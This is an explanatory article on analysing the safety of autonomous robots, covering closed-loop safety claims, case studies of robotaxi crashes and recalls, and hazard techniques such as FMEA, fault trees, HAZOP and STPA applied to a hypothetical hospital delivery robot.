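# Safety analysis of autonomous robots: predicting what a robot will do before it is deployed

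## What a robot controller is and what its safety analysis must show

The safety analysis of an autonomous robot must show, before the robot goes into service, that it will not injure people or damage its surroundings while it acts without a human operator. The aviation and nuclear power industries have done comparable analyses for decades. Autonomy makes the analysis harder because it removes the operator, whom conventional machines often rely on to handle unusual situations, as Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that the older safety processes still apply but need additions, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

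As an example, suppose an invented delivery robot, described in round numbers, carries medicines and linen along a hospital corridor. Its top speed is 1 m/s, it speeds up and brakes at 1 m/s², and its computer issues a new command every 0.1 s. The people in the corridor walk at up to 1.5 m/s, so they can move faster than the robot.

### The controller and the closed loop

A *controller* is the program that turns the robot's sensor readings, and any memory it keeps, into motor commands. Mathematically it is a function:

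$$u_t = \pi(o_t, m_t)$$

Here $t$ counts control cycles, $o_t$ is the set of sensor readings in that cycle, $m_t$ is the memory and $u_t$ is the command. For the delivery robot, the readings might be laser distances and wheel speeds, the memory might hold the route and the recent track of each person nearby, and the command is a speed for each wheel. People who train controllers from data usually call $\pi$ a *policy*. The hardware limits what $\pi$ can achieve. If the brakes can slow the robot at no more than 1 m/s², no choice of $\pi$ can make it brake harder.

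Robot controllers fall into three broad families. A hand-written controller consists of rules and equations that an engineer wrote, such as "brake if anything is closer than two metres". A controller designed to be readable has a structure that people can follow, such as a behaviour tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the program works through from the root at regular intervals. A neural-network controller consists of thousands to billions of numbers that a training process has fitted to data. Its most ambitious form, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions.

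An analyst can learn little about safety from reading the function alone. "Drive forward at 1 m/s" is a fine command in an empty corridor but a bad one behind a patient with a walking frame. Each command also changes what the sensors pick up next. If the robot swings left around a parked trolley, it now faces a doorway that was out of view, and its next command depends on what is in that doorway. The controller and the world, interacting in this way, form the *closed loop*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) state in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that safety is a property of the closed loop and is undefined until somebody specifies the controller.

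The *state*, which changes as the loop runs, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. It includes the robot's position, speed and load, the contents of its memory, where each person is and how fast they are walking, and whether the floor is wet.

### Hazards, the operating domain and a requirement that can be met

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. The obvious one here is a heavy robot moving within reach of a person. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Likelihood and severity can vary separately. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot in a building that fails to detect what is in its path. It might bruise or cut an adult, but break the bones of a small child.

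The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions, tasks and people for which the robot is meant to be safe. Setting its limits makes the safety analysis manageable. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that engineers can hardly foresee the relevant conditions when the context is unlimited, and gives the example of mobile robots among cyclists in open work yards. Choosing the level of detail takes judgement. According to Hawkins and colleagues, "doors" is too coarse an entry for an indoor robot because some laser sensors cannot detect a translucent door, so the description has to include the material. But too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyse.

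A *safety requirement*, or specification, states precisely what the robot must always or never do. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification, and a *counterexample* as a specific run that contains one.

No controller can guarantee that the hospital robot will never touch a person. People walk faster than the robot drives, so someone looking at a phone can walk into it whatever it does, even if it stands still. A requirement that a controller might be able to meet is "the robot shall never be moving when it touches a person". Suppose the robot is travelling at its full speed of 1 m/s and a person is walking straight at it at 1.5 m/s. Up to 0.1 s passes before the next command, and the robot covers 0.1 m in that time. Braking then takes 1 s and another 0.5 m. The person covers 1.65 m in those 1.1 s, so the robot needs a gap of at least 2.25 m.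 At a steady 0.2 m/s, the same calculation gives about half a metre.

With a gap of 1 m at full speed, the robot has not yet broken the requirement, but it may already be too late to avoid breaking it. Safety analysis therefore rests on the distinction between satisfying a constraint now and being safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which satisfies the constraint "do not hit the wall" at that instant but is not safe because it cannot stop in time. A state is safe if the closed loop keeps satisfying the constraint from there on. The safe states are usually a much smaller set than the states that satisfy the constraint at a given instant.

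Stopping early also has drawbacks. A robot that stopped for everyone within 2.25 m would spend visiting hours standing still in the corridor, and Hawkins and colleagues list "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard. In a hospital, a stopped robot may block an emergency team moving a bed.

### The claim

In words, a safety analysis has to support the following: from every permitted starting state, under every permitted disturbance, the closed loop never enters the unsafe set. A disturbance is anything that influences the next state and that the controller does not choose, such as a person's next step, a slippery patch or an error in a sensor reading. If $f$ describes how the world moves on by one control cycle, the claim is

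$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad \forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \ \forall w_0, w_1, \ldots \in W,\ \ \forall t \ge 0:\ \ x_t \notin F$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $X_0$ the permitted starting states, $w_t$ the disturbance in that cycle, $W$ the permitted disturbances and $F$ the unsafe set. For the delivery robot, $F$ contains every state in which the robot is moving and in contact with a person. $W$ contains every walking motion up to 1.5 m/s. An equivalent way to put it uses the *reachable set*, all the states that the closed loop can get into from the given starting states: the reachable set and $F$ must have no state in common. (Strictly, the formula only checks the state every 0.1 s, in which time the robot can travel 10 cm, so a careful analysis also covers the motion in between.)

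The condition must hold for all $t$, and nobody can check an unlimited future cycle by cycle. The usual method is to look for a set of states $S$ that contains $X_0$, contains nothing from $F$, and keeps the closed loop inside it, meaning that from any state in $S$, under any permitted disturbance, the next state is also in $S$. Checking one step from every state in $S$ then covers all time. For deterministic systems, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call such a set *forward invariant* under the given controller. They distinguish it from a *control-invariant* set, for which some sequence of commands would keep the robot inside. A control-invariant set shows that a safe controller is possible, but not that the program installed in the robot is safe.

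Disturbances make the condition stricter. The definition in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires each state in the set to have a single command that works for every disturbance in $W$. The command can't depend on the disturbance, because the robot has to choose it before finding out which way the person steps. *A Unified Safety Protection and Extension Governor* (2023) points out that some states have no such command. The analysis therefore has to ensure that the robot never enters those states.

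The claim depends heavily on what counts as "permitted". Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes manage only 0.5 m/s². The required gap at full speed goes from 2.25 m to 4.25 m, and a proof that assumed a dry floor no longer applies. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that real systems deviate from their models, and a guarantee from the model is invalid once the deviation is significant. They suggest models that include the uncertainty explicitly, which amounts to a larger $W$. This helps, but it also makes the claim harder to prove and the robot's behavior more conservative.

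$F$ can be incomplete too. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety much as above, as avoiding an unsafe subset of physical states. It then describes harms that fit this definition badly, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a space heater. Positions and speeds don't show what is wrong in these cases, and the authors consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. This is mostly not a problem for a delivery robot that only carries closed boxes to a fixed station, but it is for one that hands food to patients.

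### Exact actions, bounds and frequencies

"Can we predict what the robot will do?" runs together three tasks, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

One way to predict a robot's behavior is to predict its exact action, such as steering 12 degrees left at 14:03. Given the exact inputs, this is often trivial, even for a neural network, because one can just run the program. But nobody has the inputs in advance, so predicting the robot's exact actions requires predicting exactly what will happen in the corridor. The safety claim doesn't need exact prediction, and exact prediction wouldn't be enough to establish it, because an engineer might predict perfectly that the robot will run into a bed.

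Another task, the one that matches the formula, is to bound the possible actions. The analyst doesn't know whether the robot will go left or right around the trolley, but shows that it stays inside $S$ either way.

A safety analysis must also estimate how often harm occurs. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes. Most mistakes harm nobody, so this is not an injury rate, but it shows how low 99% reliability is. Commercial aviation reserves the term "extremely improbable" for failures that occur about once in a billion flight hours, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues cite.

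A safety analysis needs both a bound on the robot's behavior and an estimate of how often the cases outside that bound occur. Some writers emphasize the bound. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, report Koopman and Widen's position that safety means satisfying a set of constraints, one of which is sufficient risk reduction, rather than minimizing risk. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, observe that full certainty about the future is almost never achievable in unstructured real-world settings, and they expect progress from methods that offer weaker guarantees. One can combine these approaches by proving that the robot stops in time *if* the floor is dry and the laser detects the person, then measuring how often the floor is wet and how often the laser misses the person.

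Exact prediction helps the people who share the corridor with the robot. Rachman and colleagues hold that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour to use it. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot can *feel* unsafe without ever causing a hazard, because a user could not tell how it would respond. Predictability to users is therefore a real product requirement, but a nurse's confidence about where the robot will go is not evidence that it will stop.

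### The steps, and why testing everything is hopeless

Hawkins and colleagues divide their process into eight stages, which feed a structured safety argument. Stripped down, and leaving aside the legal duties that apply to manufacturers, an analysis goes like this:

1. Fix the operating domain, and say what the robot does on its own. An office delivery robot, for example, may leave the loading of packages to a human.
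2. Find the hazards. The York guidance describes each hazardous scenario as an activity, a condition in the surroundings and a decision: the robot is following its path, a static object is in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction.
3. Write safety requirements that deal with those hazards.
4. Show that the controller meets them, by proof, simulation, physical trials or some mixture. On simulation, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) complains that the York process encourages engineers to cover the scenarios but offers little guidance on how.
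5. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input from elsewhere, since it depends on ethics, law and how people perceive the risk.

In practice the order is a loop. A design review in step 4 may well turn up a hazard that step 2 missed.

Trying every situation would take too long to be a substitute for theory. Take 30 independent yes/no conditions in the corridor, such as whether the floor is wet, the fire door is open, there is a trolley by the wall, or somebody is walking with a drip stand. They give $2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ combinations. Physical trials at one a minute would take about 2,000 years. A simulator that ran a thousand trials a second would finish in under two weeks, but behaviour unfolds over time. Two such situations in a row give $2^{60}$ combinations, which would take the same simulator some 36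 million years. The count is lower when conditions depend on each other, but distances and speeds can take many values, which raises it by more.

Arguments about sets are attractive because one statement, such as "every gap of at least 2.25 m", can cover infinitely many situations. But it covers only the situations somebody thought to describe, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that no list of scenarios can be exhaustive for a complex open environment. The scenarios to worry about are both unsafe and unknown.

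A collision can result from uncertainty in the controller, in perception or in the surroundings. The York guidance separates the first two with a table that compares the real state of the world with the robot's internal estimate of it. If the robot continues at full speed towards an object that its estimate includes, the decision is at fault. If the estimate omits the object, the decision is reasonable but is based on a perception error. Hawkins and colleagues leave the estimate out of the definition of a hazardous scenario because a wrong estimate is only a hypothesis about the cause.

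A robot can also fail because of its surroundings, even when its controller and sensors work as designed. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) describes a warehouse robot that repeatedly fails to deliver packages from the counter to a storage area. Nobody can tell from the failures alone whether the policy is bad or the building's layout would make even a good policy fail.

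## Accident reports and unexpected behaviour in deployed robots

Accident investigators also have to separate bad decisions from bad perception and bad surroundings, but they usually have the robot's logs. The best-documented cases involve driverless cars, because US agencies publish crash investigations and recall notices. A driverless car has the same kind of closed loop as the hospital delivery robot, but can travel twenty times as fast or more.

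### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk, and the road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

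The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). That was early enough to stop, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It assigned each object a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path from the typical goal of that class and the object's past positions. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "other" and "vehicle" several times before classifying her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Each change of class erased her past positions, so the software usually treated her as standing still. When a class lasted long enough for a new track to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would, so it did not predict in either case that she would be in front of the car.

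The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted her crossing even if it had. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept detecting that person and kept the same classification.

The software did not predict that the woman would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around her. Another rule then delayed braking. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so whenever avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking, or a very abrupt onset, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator at that point, and she had been looking down towards her phone. After that second, the car could no longer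 avoid the collision within its braking limit, and in that situation it was designed only to sound a warning and slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, the classification errors used up the distance the car needed to stop. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop. The car was still some 50 m from the woman when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so even then a correct prediction would have allowed it to stop in time. By 1.5 seconds before impact, only about 28 m remained.

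This crash was predictable, because people do cross roads between crosswalks, at night and with bicycles. An analyst could have found the flaw on paper by asking what path the software predicts for a moving object whose class keeps changing. NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed what it called the anticipated risk from its system's functional limitations. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its class changes, and to brake as hard as the limit allows even when a collision is unavoidable.

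### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent with a law firm's report on the same events.

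A woman was crossing against the signal, in clear sight of a robotaxi. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane, but then stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way and another car was approaching. The robotaxi's predicted paths for the woman and that car were consistent with a collision, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users. She re-entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later.

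A Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian made its worst decision after the impact, when it stood still for a twentieth of a second and then drove off again. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, which required it to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software misidentified where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors, though a side camera showed her legs throughout. The robotaxi dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before the software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car. If it hadn't detected the slip, the car might have continued for 100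 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

Predicting the dragging did not require predicting the exact sequence of events that led to it. Few analysts would have written down that sequence, and Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such a collision. But a person can end up under a car after a fall, a direct hit or a shove from another vehicle, and driving off is dangerous in all of these cases. The analyst only has to ask in which states the pull-over rule does harm. Koopman argues that a car which has probably just struck a pedestrian and lost track of her should need permission from remote staff before it moves. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. It also identified no hardware or software failure, so a search for broken parts would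 have found nothing.

The delivery robot could have the same flaw. A rule to clear the corridor after a bump is sensible unless the bump has knocked a patient down in front of the robot, which could then run them over.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, were stopping for such buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software already had a feature that kept the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change,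 the software sometimes classified the stopped car as blocking the bus, and the car drove off to make room.

The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed an update that prioritises staying stopped for the bus over making way.

This problem should have been easy to catch, because the requirement is short and exact and a simulator can replay school-bus stops against every new release. But the developers had changed only the prediction software, not the make-way feature. An engineer who tested the prediction software alone might well have found it better than before, even though a change to one part of the closed loop puts the safety claim about the whole system in doubt.

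Waymo cars have continued to pass stopped school buses since the software update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted 19 incidents, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured the district about the software. Some of those five might involve cars that had not yet received the update, but later incidents cannot. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB's findings are preliminary.

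On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had updated every car. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The recall closed off one route to an unsafe state, but a wrong answer from a human assistant was another. An analysis that starts from the requirement ("never pass the bus") would have to look for both.

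### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars had a suitable rule, which was to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. These requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The outage also took down cellular networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a serious problem in an earthquake or a fire.

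A backlog can form suddenly when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute and reaches 300 after an hour.

A test of one car at one dark signal would have missed this. To predict it, an analyst has to include the whole fleet and its remote staff in the state, and work out how a single event affects all of them at once. Waymo's confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, which wrongly suggested that it would work in this one. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system handles each car independently. Waymo paused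 its service during the outage and has since announced updates that give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

### Construction zones and floods

Two Waymo recalls from 2026 concern roads that should have been closed to the cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one of them, which covers 3,871 cars, and lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

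The problem recurred in November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that a day later another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

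On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and describes an interim remedy in which Waymo narrowed the operating domain by no longer sending cars to faster roads at times and places with a raised flood risk. This remedy depends on the accuracy of the flood forecast. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

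Floods and roadworks are obvious road hazards, but it is hard to specify what an autonomous car must do about them precisely enough to test. For example, the rule "slow down for water" works for a puddle but not for a deep flood, and tests that used only puddles would not reveal the problem.

### Factory robots and humanoids

Factory robots have a much longer accident record. Larry Layne's study of US workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 found 41 that involved robots. Most of the robots were stationary, and many of the deaths happened when a robot moved under its own power and struck someone maintaining it. A fence keeps workers away from the robot, but maintenance takes them inside the fence. An analyst who considered only normal production would miss the work that brings people closest to the robot, even though factories schedule that work in advance.

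Humanoid robots have hardly any accident record yet. In 2026 the newspaper Mint described two incidents that had spread online. One humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Mint gave no technical cause for either. Humanoid makers told the paper they knew of no one their robots had seriously hurt or killed.

That statement is weak evidence of safety, because the makers have an interest in the answer and humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces. Some of those already in use, such as the ones the American company Agility has placed in a car-parts factory, work inside a Plexiglas cage. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds, so a fall alone could injure someone badly.

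### Sorting the cases by cause

Most of these accidents have more than one cause. The table sorts them into three kinds: the design did not account for the situation, the software or a person misjudged the situation, or a sensible rule was applied in a situation where it did harm.

| Case | No provision in the design | Wrong perception | Sensible rule, wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | No goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Class kept changing, which erased the woman's track | Wait one second before hard braking, to avoid false alarms |
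| Cruise | Collisions between other road users | Run-over taken for a side impact | Pull over after a collision |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | | Car judged to be in the bus's way | Make way for priority vehicles |
| Waymo, school bus (January 2026) | | Remote assistant answered "No" | |
| Waymo, power outage | Many cars needing help at once | | Ask for confirmation when unsure |
| Waymo, construction zones | | Zone not recognised, in some cases | Avoid other freeway hazards |
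| Waymo, flood | | | Slow down for water |

The last column has the most cells filled in. Seven hand-picked cases can't show how common each cause is, and someone else might fill in a few cells differently. The pattern still matters for choosing methods, because engineers had added several of these rules to make the car safer or more considerate, and each rule would probably pass a test in the situation they had in mind. To find the flaw, an analyst has to look for states in which following each rule does harm.

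Analysts cannot list every way in which sensor data may lead the software to a wrong estimate, but they can assume that the estimate is wrong and check what the controller does next. In Tempe, analysts who assumed that an object's class could change at any moment would have found the problem without knowing why the classes changed.

The three entries in the first column are the hardest to deal with in advance, but none is very unusual. People cross roads in the middle of a block, cars hit pedestrians, and power cuts affect whole districts.

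### The limits of case reports

Accidents are easy to call predictable after they happen. Before the Cruise crash, a person under the car after a collision would have been one of thousands of possible scenarios on a list, and somebody would have had to judge it worth the engineering time. Saying that an analysis "could have" found a flaw means that a known method leads to it, but a competent team might still not have found it before the accident. The same caution applies to repairs. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have braked for the woman in Tempe more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune reports. But Uber revised the software after studying that crash, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar situation.

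Reports also cover only some incidents. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a single media report. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. A district without such cameras could have as many violations without reporting any.

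The people who write the reports often have a stake in them too. Waymo supplied the explanations in its own recall notices. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that wrote the Cruise report represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors'. Koopman notes that both Cruise reports exclude safety engineering from their scope.

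Case reports rarely count the situations that went well. Twelve citations would imply a much higher failure rate if Waymo's cars had met a thousand stopped school buses that autumn than if they had met a million, but the recall notice doesn't give the number. Waymo did report that its cars handled 7,000 dark signals during the power outage, but not how many cars got stuck. The failure rate would be about 1% if 70 did and about 9% if 700 did. Crash rates per mile don't capture these failures, because a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash.

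## Finding hazards by expert analysis

Hazard analysis starts before there are any accidents to report. People who know the robot and the building go through the design together, using a fixed set of prompts, and write down every way they can see the robot causing harm. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) point out in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, a study from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, that manufacturers will have to show they have identified every reasonably foreseeable hazard.

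Industry has more than 100 techniques for finding hazards, but analysts regularly use only a few, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Most of the common techniques are older than autonomous robots. Seward, Bradley and Margrave described the shortcomings of these techniques for mobile robots as early as 1994, in *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*.

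### Failure modes and fault trees

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts go through the design part by part. They write down each way the part can fail, what could cause the failure and what it would do to the robot. They then score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

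If the hospital robot's laser scanner goes dead, the readings stop and the computer can react at once. But the scanner might instead freeze and keep sending its last scan. If that scan showed an empty corridor, the robot will drive at full speed towards anyone who steps out. A team might score this failure 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 144. A flat battery might score 3 × 5 × 2 = 30.

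These numbers help a team decide what to fix first, but they are cruder than they look. A failure that would kill someone (10), almost never happens (1) and is fairly easy to detect (3) also scores 30, the same as the flat battery, though few people would treat the two failures the same way.

*Fault tree analysis* (FTA) goes in the opposite direction. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Analysts start from one accident, ask which events could cause it, and join those events with AND and OR. They repeat this for each event until they reach basic events that they don't need to break down further. Then they look for the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the accident.

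Suppose the hospital robot has a camera as well as a laser, and the accident is that it fails to brake for a person in its path:

$$T = (L \land K) \lor M$$

Here $L$ means that the laser misses the person, $K$ means that the camera misses the person, and $M$ means that the brakes don't respond. The minimal cut sets are $\{L, K\}$ and $\{M\}$. If each sensor misses one person in 1,000 and the brakes fail one time in 100,000, the total probability is about $10^{-6} + 10^{-5}$, or 11 in a million. Brake failure accounts for 10 of those 11, so a third sensor would hardly help.

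That sum assumes that the two sensors fail independently, but the tree would look the same if they didn't. Someone half hidden behind a linen trolley is hard for both sensors to detect. If the camera misses one in ten of the people whom the laser misses, the total rises to 110 in a million, most of it from the sensors.

The basic probabilities are also hard to get. Dogramadzi and colleagues describe a team that listed a search-and-rescue robot's failures with FMEA and then drew a fault tree for each one. The trees were useful as diagrams, but the team had trouble finding failure rates for software modules and human errors. Even published failure rates for hardware may not apply in a collapsed building.

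### Guide words

*HAZOP* (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. Analysts look at what flows into and out of a system, which is fluids in a chemical plant and mostly data and commands in a robot. They combine each flow with each of these guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. They drop the combinations that make no sense, then work out what each remaining one would mean in this system and what harm could follow.

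For the hospital robot's speed command, "more" means the robot drives faster than its controller intended. "Reverse" means it drives backward, into anyone behind it. "As well as" might mean a second command arrives from the hospital's dispatch computer while the first is still in force. This last hazard is less obvious, so it is more useful to list.

SHARD, a variant from the University of York, uses guide words based on a survey of software failures: omission, commission, early, late, coarse and subtle. A "coarse" error is an impossible value, such as a distance of minus 3 m, which the software can reject. A "subtle" error is a wrong value that looks plausible. For example, if the laser measures 2.6 m to an approaching person who is really 2.1 m away, the robot at full speed no longer has the 2.25 m it needs to stop.

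### STPA on the command "brake"

For many of the cars in the accident reports, listing broken parts would not have revealed a fault. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004, is meant for such cases. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as specified.

Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, not to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe case.

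Two hazards for the hospital robot are that it is moving when it touches a person and that it is standing where an emergency team needs to pass. In its control structure, staff send the robot jobs, the controller commands the wheels and brakes, and the laser and wheel sensors send back readings. The table shows the analysis for one command, "brake".

| Command | Unsafe case | Requirement | Broken part? |
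|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The laser freezes on a scan of an empty corridor, and a person steps out | Brake if successive scans are exactly identical | Laser |
| Not given | A patient leans on a parked trolley, the software takes them for one fixed object, and the patient steps out | Slow to 0.2 m/s beside anything that could include or hide a person | None |
| Given | A nurse is walking 0.3 m behind the robot when it brakes hard | Limit speed so that the robot stops before a follower reaches it | None |
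| Too early | The robot stops for a distant visitor and stands in mid-corridor as an emergency bed arrives | Move to the wall before stopping, unless a person is within stopping distance | None |
| Too late | On a wet floor, the robot brakes 2.25 m from an approaching person when it needs 4.25 m | Assume a wet floor unless the robot has measured better grip | None |
| Stopped too soon | A patient falls below the laser's line of sight, and the robot releases the brakes and drives on | After losing track of a person nearby, stay stopped until staff confirm that the path is clear | None |
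| Kept up too long | The power supply fails, the brakes lock, and the robot blocks a fire door | Staff can release the brakes by hand and push the robot aside | Power supply |

Five of the seven cases involve no broken part. An analyst is most likely to miss the case of the nurse walking behind the robot, because braking seems safe. Suppose she is looking at a chart and walking 0.3 m behind the robot, with both moving at 1 m/s. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s², she reaches it after about 0.8 s, while it is still moving at about 0.2 m/s. This breaks the requirement that the robot never be moving when it touches a person, and it would not have happened if the robot had kept driving. If both move at a speed $v$, the gap closes by $v^2/2$ before the robot stops, so with a gap of 0.3 m the robot should go no faster than about 0.77 m/s. It also needs a rear-facing sensor, which the designers may not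 have planned for.

Some of these requirements conflict. A robot that stays stopped until staff confirm that the path is clear may block an emergency bed while it waits. It also depends on somebody answering promptly, and waiting for answers was the bottleneck for Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power outage. Slowing down beside every trolley could make deliveries so late that the hospital stops using the robot. STPA reveals such conflicts, but people still have to decide which risk to accept.

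The prompts also don't guarantee a complete table. Every unsafe "brake" command fits one of the four kinds, but the team still has to think of the situations that make the command unsafe. The trolley, the nurse and the wet floor came from thinking about hospitals, and a team that has never watched a corridor during visiting hours would probably write a shorter table.

### What the robot may meet that has nothing to do with its task

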